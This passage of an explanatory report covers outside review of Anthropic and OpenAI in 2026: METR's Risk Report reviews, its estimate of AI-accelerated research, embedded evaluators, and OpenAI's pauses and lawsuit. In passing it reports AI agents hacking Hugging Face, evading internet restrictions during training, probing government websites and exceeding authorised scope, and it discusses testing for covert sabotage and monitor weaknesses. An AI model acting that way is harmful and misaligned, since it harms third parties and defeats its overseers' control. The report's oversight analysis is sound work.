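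METR's reviews did not cover what The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. Anthropic reported this in the section on chemical and biological weapons, while METR's two reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research. The lapse had ended months before the report came out, and the public learned of it from Anthropic rather than from a reviewer.

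The reviews also came too late to affect decisions about the models they covered:

| Anthropic's report | Published | METR's review | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 0 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 |
| February Risk Report, automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 |
| August Risk Report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |

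The longer gaps do not prove that METR missed a deadline, because the policy's 30 days start when the reviewer receives the report, and Anthropic only asks reviewers to finish within that time. But if a review takes two months and a new report comes out every three to six months, the review will often describe models that the company has already surpassed.

### Reports in place of a stop rule

Anthropic justifies the 2026 rewrite of its RSP by arguing that a company cannot make the world safe by pausing alone. In the RSP, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to plan for. It now separates what it will do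 by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

Risk Reports also have a practical advantage over a stop rule, because a company can present uncertain evidence in them without having to turn it into a yes or no. A stop rule needs a measurable threshold, and Anthropic had already found it difficult to say whether Opus 4.6 had crossed one. A company in that position could stop too early or persuade itself that it was still just below the threshold.

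Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and sees trust as its central principle, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites another critic, aysja, who sees Anthropic's doubts about measuring dangerous abilities as a bad sign for self-governance, because a company that cannot tell how dangerous its models are has reason to be more cautious.

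Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the rewrite in a list of Anthropic's recent failings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the changes to the policy were necessary for flexibility, and that Anthropic is far more effective at raising industry standards if it is among the leading companies. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

The critics are right that reviewed reports serve a different purpose from a stop rule. Inadequate safeguards were supposed to prevent training or release under the old policy. The new policy lets Anthropic proceed with both even if a reviewer finds that it has not made its case. Anthropic's argument about competition may justify dropping the old promise, but it is not a reason to think that reviews can replace it.

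But the old "stop rule" was weaker than its name suggests. Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could rewrite the policy with its board's agreement, as it eventually did. The rule did make the company prepare safeguards before it needed them, which Anthropic counts among the policy's past successes. The new version keeps those safeguards against biological and chemical weapons.

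In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to doubt the reports' value, because Anthropic disclosed a great deal that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming. This is compatible with his complaint about the policy, because outsiders can know more about Anthropic's risks even though the company now promises less about how it will respond to them.

The rewrite expanded Anthropic's mandate on paper by removing a limit the company had placed on itself. The reviews did not cause this. Anthropic's stated reason was competition, which would have applied with or without METR. The reviews may have indirectly helped expand the mandate by making the change easier to defend, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have kept the old rule.

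Anthropic did limit itself during the same months. According to Amodei, it had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners could use them, and he believes this had a considerable commercial cost. He presents the delay as the company's own choice, and the RSP's rules on outside review would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the models sooner.

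## METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

METR's first reviews of Anthropic judged the quality of an argument. The assessment it published on 5 November 2026 was closer to a measurement. It estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the speedup came from AI doing part of the work. Anthropic's RSP contains a threshold for this, and five days later the company told investors that it had met the threshold.

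The threshold exists because AI could help researchers build better AI, which would then help them more. In the extreme version of this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor with no human involvement.

### What METR saw

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment was a one-off, separate from the programme that places evaluators inside the company, but METR used the same access for its regular review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research.

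METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of evidence at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw:

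- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- years of data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and how much computing power it uses
- headcounts, and records of which employees had contributed which advances
- the amount of code staff produced and the money they spent running AI agents
- internal surveys, and internal documents on research that AI had done by itself

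METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance but left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant data. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the best informed on the question, met often with METR's team and did some of the analysis. METR therefore depended on the company for help as well as data, though McCandlish says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions.

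The unreleased models affected the result, and nobody outside Anthropic could have included them in an estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October.

### The estimate

To assess whether progress had doubled, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that the index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, so the index links easy tests to hard ones.

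The method comes from exam scoring. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores, even if most models have taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and has few scores in common with the public data.

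METR then compared how fast the index score of Anthropic's best model rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. Those models also make it hard to argue that there was one jump, with the Mythos models, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue this.

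The statistical interval covers only uncertainty in the index. METR also considered the interviews and other data, and judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team held this view, but some disagreed.

METR is confident that Anthropic was not simply increasing the computing power it uses for training faster than before. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It found no obstacle likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as more data arrived.

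*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's reasons why the estimate may be wrong. It may be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, because METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice.

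METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely, since research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Mowshowitz reports that the result surprised them, and he had not expected that reaction.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

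METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. The RSP similarly notes that doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress.

METR also has its own evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used models from early 2025 that are far weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself means little now. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust a poll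 about how much AI helps.

In May, METR had objected to the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. In November, METR also had the index and the efficiency data, and the polls mattered much less.

### The threshold, clause by clause

Anthropic can meet the RSP's threshold for automated research in two ways, one of which is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. METR's findings do not suggest that Anthropic has such models, since staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

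The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

| Condition in the RSP | Nearest finding by METR | Met by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI | About 1.6 times (calculated below) | Probably not |
| Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped significantly | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025; interval 1.5 to 2.8 | Too close to call |
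| Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling | About 80% of the acceleration | Yes, if progress has doubled |
| The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration | A "significant risk" of it | Open to argument |

The first two conditions use different baselines, and the 1.9 figure applies only to the second. The first requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving now without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the other causes alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18. The actual rate of 1.9 is about 1.6 times that. On the same assumption, the measured rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one, which is just within METR's interval, to be double what Anthropic could have managed without AI.

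This calculation deserves little weight because the 80% figure is so uncertain. If AI were responsible for all of the acceleration, the ratio would be 1.9 with either baseline. METR expects diminishing returns, so research might have slowed by now without AI, in which case the first ratio could be above 2.

The second condition requires Anthropic to compare its present pace with its fastest earlier run over at least three generations of models, whereas METR used the average for a whole period. A faster run within that period would bring the ratio below 1.9. But if AI was already a significant help in 2025, those months do not belong in the baseline, and leaving them out could raise the ratio above 2.

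Anthropic admits in the RSP that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and does not say how sure it must be that the threshold has been crossed. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out, so a company could use it to justify either waiting or acting cautiously. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside the RSP and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR itself thought it plausible that the mid-July models had done so.

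None of them could decide the matter. That is up to Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation.

### Anthropic says it has crossed

Anthropic's view of how much AI was accelerating its research changed quickly. In August, it said AI was making the work significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later concluded that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. In September, with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5, and the figure of 1.7 came later.

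Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the next amendment, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not claim to have observed this in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

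As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. The RSP counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so Anthropic did not have to wait for an estimate safely above 2. This is sensible for a warning threshold, because the feedback loop may be well under way by the time the data are clear.

METR's report came out five days before the announcement and probably made it harder to put off, though Anthropic might well have made the announcement that winter anyway. Anthropic had seen METR's findings before publication, and McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own. A company about to publish a prospectus would also have found it awkward to deny what its outside assessor considered plausible. But Anthropic's own estimates had been rising for months, and companies that sell shares have a legal duty to warn investors of serious risks. In the sentence Zinner quotes, Anthropic relies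 on its own expectations.

### What crossing requires

The main consequence is that any heavily redacted Risk Report on a model past the threshold must undergo outside review. It is unclear whether this rule already applies. Anthropic has said that it has met the threshold as a company, because of models still to come, but has denied that Mythos 5.2 meets it. Read literally, the rule takes effect only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold. A stricter reading would apply it from the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic again chooses which reading to follow, and its choice could delay compulsory review by a whole report.

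Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic has made two promises to delay, but both depend on evidence about its rivals that it is unlikely to have. Dario Amodei has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead seems unlikely. Anthropic also concedes in the RSP that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

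The policy also lists safeguards that Anthropic plans for models at this level, including ambitious security research, regular tests for hidden or harmful aims, and logs of all important development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Another is an internal team or system that is better at finding ways round the company's safeguards than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic finished this last safeguard on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It had set the goal in February, so METR's finding cannot have prompted the work. Missing a roadmap goal would not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model.

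A finding of dangerous acceleration triggers another report, but the reviewers who write it cannot restrict the developer either.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Some of its most important findings did depend on it. METR also published a table of the main evidence showing what it could and could not discuss.

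McCandlish defended the cuts but acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive, and that explaining exactly what was speeding Anthropic up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

The argument about a roadmap is serious, because a safety report that taught rivals how to accelerate would defeat its own purpose. But the same cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider cannot tell which motive explains any given cut. A reader who wants to know whether the true figure is nearer 1.3 or 3 has little evidence beyond the index and METR's word.

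METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal on a question this important. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it all together. Seeing the evidence therefore did not settle the question for them, and giving access to more people with different assumptions might have helped.

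Mowshowitz would have liked fewer cuts but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Giving the full text to a government body would address McCandlish's concern about rivals, if that body could keep it confidential.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the RSP's compulsory review. When the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much, the review is supposed to help by letting a trusted outsider read the rest. But the outsider still cannot publish confidential information, and most of the evidence on research speed is confidential. In November the public got a trusted outsider's conclusion with most of the reasons blacked out, and a compulsory review could easily have the same result.

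### The delay announced on 30 November

McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the RSP and what new precautions it was taking. The filing of 10 November gave a short answer on the RSP. On 30 November Amodei described several precautions in an essay calling for legislation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces his announcement, gives the details:

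- **Training.** Anthropic postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security and alignment was not good enough by then.
- **Internal use.** For 14 days after training, a new model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except for safety research.
- **Release.** Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

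Together, these narrowed Anthropic's mandate more than anything else that followed a METR review, but they do not show that METR caused the narrowing. Amodei said that the training delay was meant to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had led to it. He had already called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still at work. The RSP did not require the delay.

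The 14-day rule is the most closely connected to METR's findings, because it interrupts the loop that METR had measured. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. METR's report was independent evidence that the problem was real, but Anthropic's own figures supported the same conclusion, and he could have based the rule on those alone.

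## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR wrote most of its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports from material that Anthropic sent it. In February 2026 it tried assessing four companies at once. By November it had staff working in Anthropic's offices and an agreement to assess models inside OpenAI. OpenAI had also signed up three other organisations.

### The four-company pilot

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. METR wanted to know what could go wrong with the AI agents these companies use internally, an agent being a model that carries out long tasks on its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March and describes these steps:

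1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that a model writes out while it works.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
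5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

METR assessed companies instead of individual models so that it could repeat the assessment at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model. It calls for the whole industry to adopt such periodic assessments.

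Any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved non-public information for the public report. METR would normally have written its private report by then, so a company could have read an unfavorable assessment and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. All four named companies stayed to the end, but outsiders cannot tell whether any others joined and withdrew. These four would benefit less from the right to leave silently in a second round, because readers would notice if one of them was missing.

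The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without being mentioned.

METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings but says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

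The report does not compare the four developers, which limits its effect on their mandates. A customer or regulator who wants to favour the safest developer cannot use the report to identify it, so no developer is likely to win or lose business because of the report.

METR does not depend on the companies for money. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models. A reader commented under METR's summary of the pilot that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

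METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It is unclear whether this has begun. Its updates page listed no second report on 23 November, but the page shows only finished work and omits even the first report.

### METR moves into Anthropic

In his 12 September 2026 essay calling for slower progress, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do this too.

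CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish when negotiating terms, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October METR published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its programme the next day.

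According to the announcement quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may tell them anything they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of the architecture of the company's neural networks.

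METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

These terms are much better than the ones METR had before. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and it made heavy cuts to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

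The effect of the new terms depends on how Anthropic interprets the narrow categories. The model architecture category could matter a great deal, since some designs may make it harder to see what a model is doing. A source told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk had already caused disputes between evaluators and developers.

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower levels:

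- **First level.** Evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second level.** They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level, so Anthropic can block its review. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, where Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month lapse in its bioweapon filters. Anthropic says that afterwards it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

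Anthropic compares the programme to banking supervision, in which regulators keep resident examiners in the largest banks. Banks, however, cannot choose or ignore their examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities.

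Reuters writes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic instead describes them as part of the company's commitment to "pacing the frontier", according to ETV Bharat. METR's team had been in place for over six weeks when Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November. The evaluators may have influenced that decision privately, but there is no public evidence of this.

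### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It gave each of four organisations a different task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe:

- **Apollo Research** is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Six people will work on this for four months and publish two reports.
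- **METR** is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
- **Transluce** is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out what they miss.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs.

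Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It could easily make models safer, but it is more likely to help OpenAI train its next model than to stop it.

The two programmes compare as follows:

| | Anthropic: METR's team | OpenAI: the four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date reported | Apollo: four months. Unclear for the others |
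| Systems seen | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Models, code, training data and monitoring systems that OpenAI selects for each task |
| Talking to staff | As freely as a colleague, within the same limits | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before it talks to others |
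| Choice of questions | METR assesses risks, incidents and company practices | A set task for each; METR chooses its priorities within one training run |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information; in Apollo's case this can include evidence for its conclusions |
| Veto | None | None announced, but OpenAI redacts before publication |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none. Unclear for the others |

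Apollo's terms give it some real protections. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It may also list the questions it could not assess.

The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule should keep rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. But if an employee warns Apollo about a problem that left no written record, the public will probably learn about it only if OpenAI confirms it.

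### "Employee-like access"

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR reported that many AI safety researchers felt OpenAI had broken this promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. In her view, these conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

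Mother Jones objected to how much control OpenAI has over the assessments. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and the staff they may speak to, and it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

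Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since he thought nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, and he approved of its choice of assessors. But he too concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

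The critics are right about the promise. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would struggle to do their job. Still, the programme is a big improvement on what OpenAI had offered before. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face in July, their three researchers got six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six people with four months and a few well-defined questions should produce much firmer answers, although they are less likely to find a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

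### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the beginning of October, six weeks before the programme's launch, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages to the outside researcher to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says they broke clear policies on sensitive information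 and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property, and called the firings pretextual in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

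There isn't enough public evidence to decide between the two accounts. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution. OpenAI has not published what it thinks the researchers disclosed, possibly for legal reasons. If the researchers did share model designs, Anthropic's rules would have forbidden it too, since its staff may not discuss architecture with METR.

The dismissals may damage outside review whichever account is true. An evaluator who works inside a company depends on employees to point out what to examine, and an employee who has just seen a colleague lose his job over contact with METR will hesitate to do so. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.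 But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI would have said so in any case, and wants it to show employees by its actions that they can speak safely.

The approved list that followed in November makes clear to some staff whether they may talk to Apollo, though the three had probably hoped for a different answer.

### What the White House Accord asks

OpenAI gave another reason for its programme, saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

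The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI describes its own obligation as independent assessment of its safety controls. That is much less than Altman promised 17 days before the signing, because an assessor can examine safety controls without anything like an employee's access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the Accord in its announcement but not Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from the pledge.

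The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains, although Donald Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it might face embarrassment or political pressure, but the Accord itself imposes no penalty.

Complying also brings the companies little direct benefit. American developers do not need a federal permit to train or release a model, so a good assessment cannot help them get one. Signing did not protect OpenAI from legal action either, since California sued it seven weeks later. The companies may benefit indirectly if the Accord helps keep Congress from passing stricter rules, but developers that never signed would benefit too.

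### What stopped work at OpenAI

OpenAI cut back its own activity several times in 2026, before the November programme existed:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | Announced 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities |
| Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Announced 18 August | The July attack on Hugging Face |
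| Most training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | By 25 September | Incidents involving its agents |
| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported 28 September | Internal tests |

Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) describes the first of these steps, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August training pause. METR and Redwood published their report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. They may have shared their findings with OpenAI earlier, but the attack itself was reason enough to pause training. The most important outsider in July was the victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

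Accounts differ on what led to the September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes it to an agent that got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to its agents' actions rather than to a reviewer's finding.

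GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test limiting a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in OpenAI's own tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI imposed restrictions in 2026 in response to incidents and internal tests, and there is no public evidence that an outside review led to any of them. It also decided how long each restriction would last. After pausing training in September, it said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it did not promise to wait for an outside assessor to agree. If it had, a favourable assessment would have allowed training to restart, and an unfavourable one would have prolonged the pause.

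Outside reviewers can still be useful to OpenAI. METR reported on 22 October that one of its researchers and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several weaknesses that were new to the company. OpenAI redacted some of the findings. Work like this can prevent another incident, and so another pause. In that case, the review would leave OpenAI with more freedom than it would otherwise have had, though nobody could prove it.

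### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests. He says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

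Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance and has broken California's unfair competition law. He wants a judge to order changes to its business practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation, which would probably be a small sum for OpenAI unless the court finds a great many violations.

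OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found in its own models. It cites in its defence its efforts since July, including the independent reports it has published on the incident.

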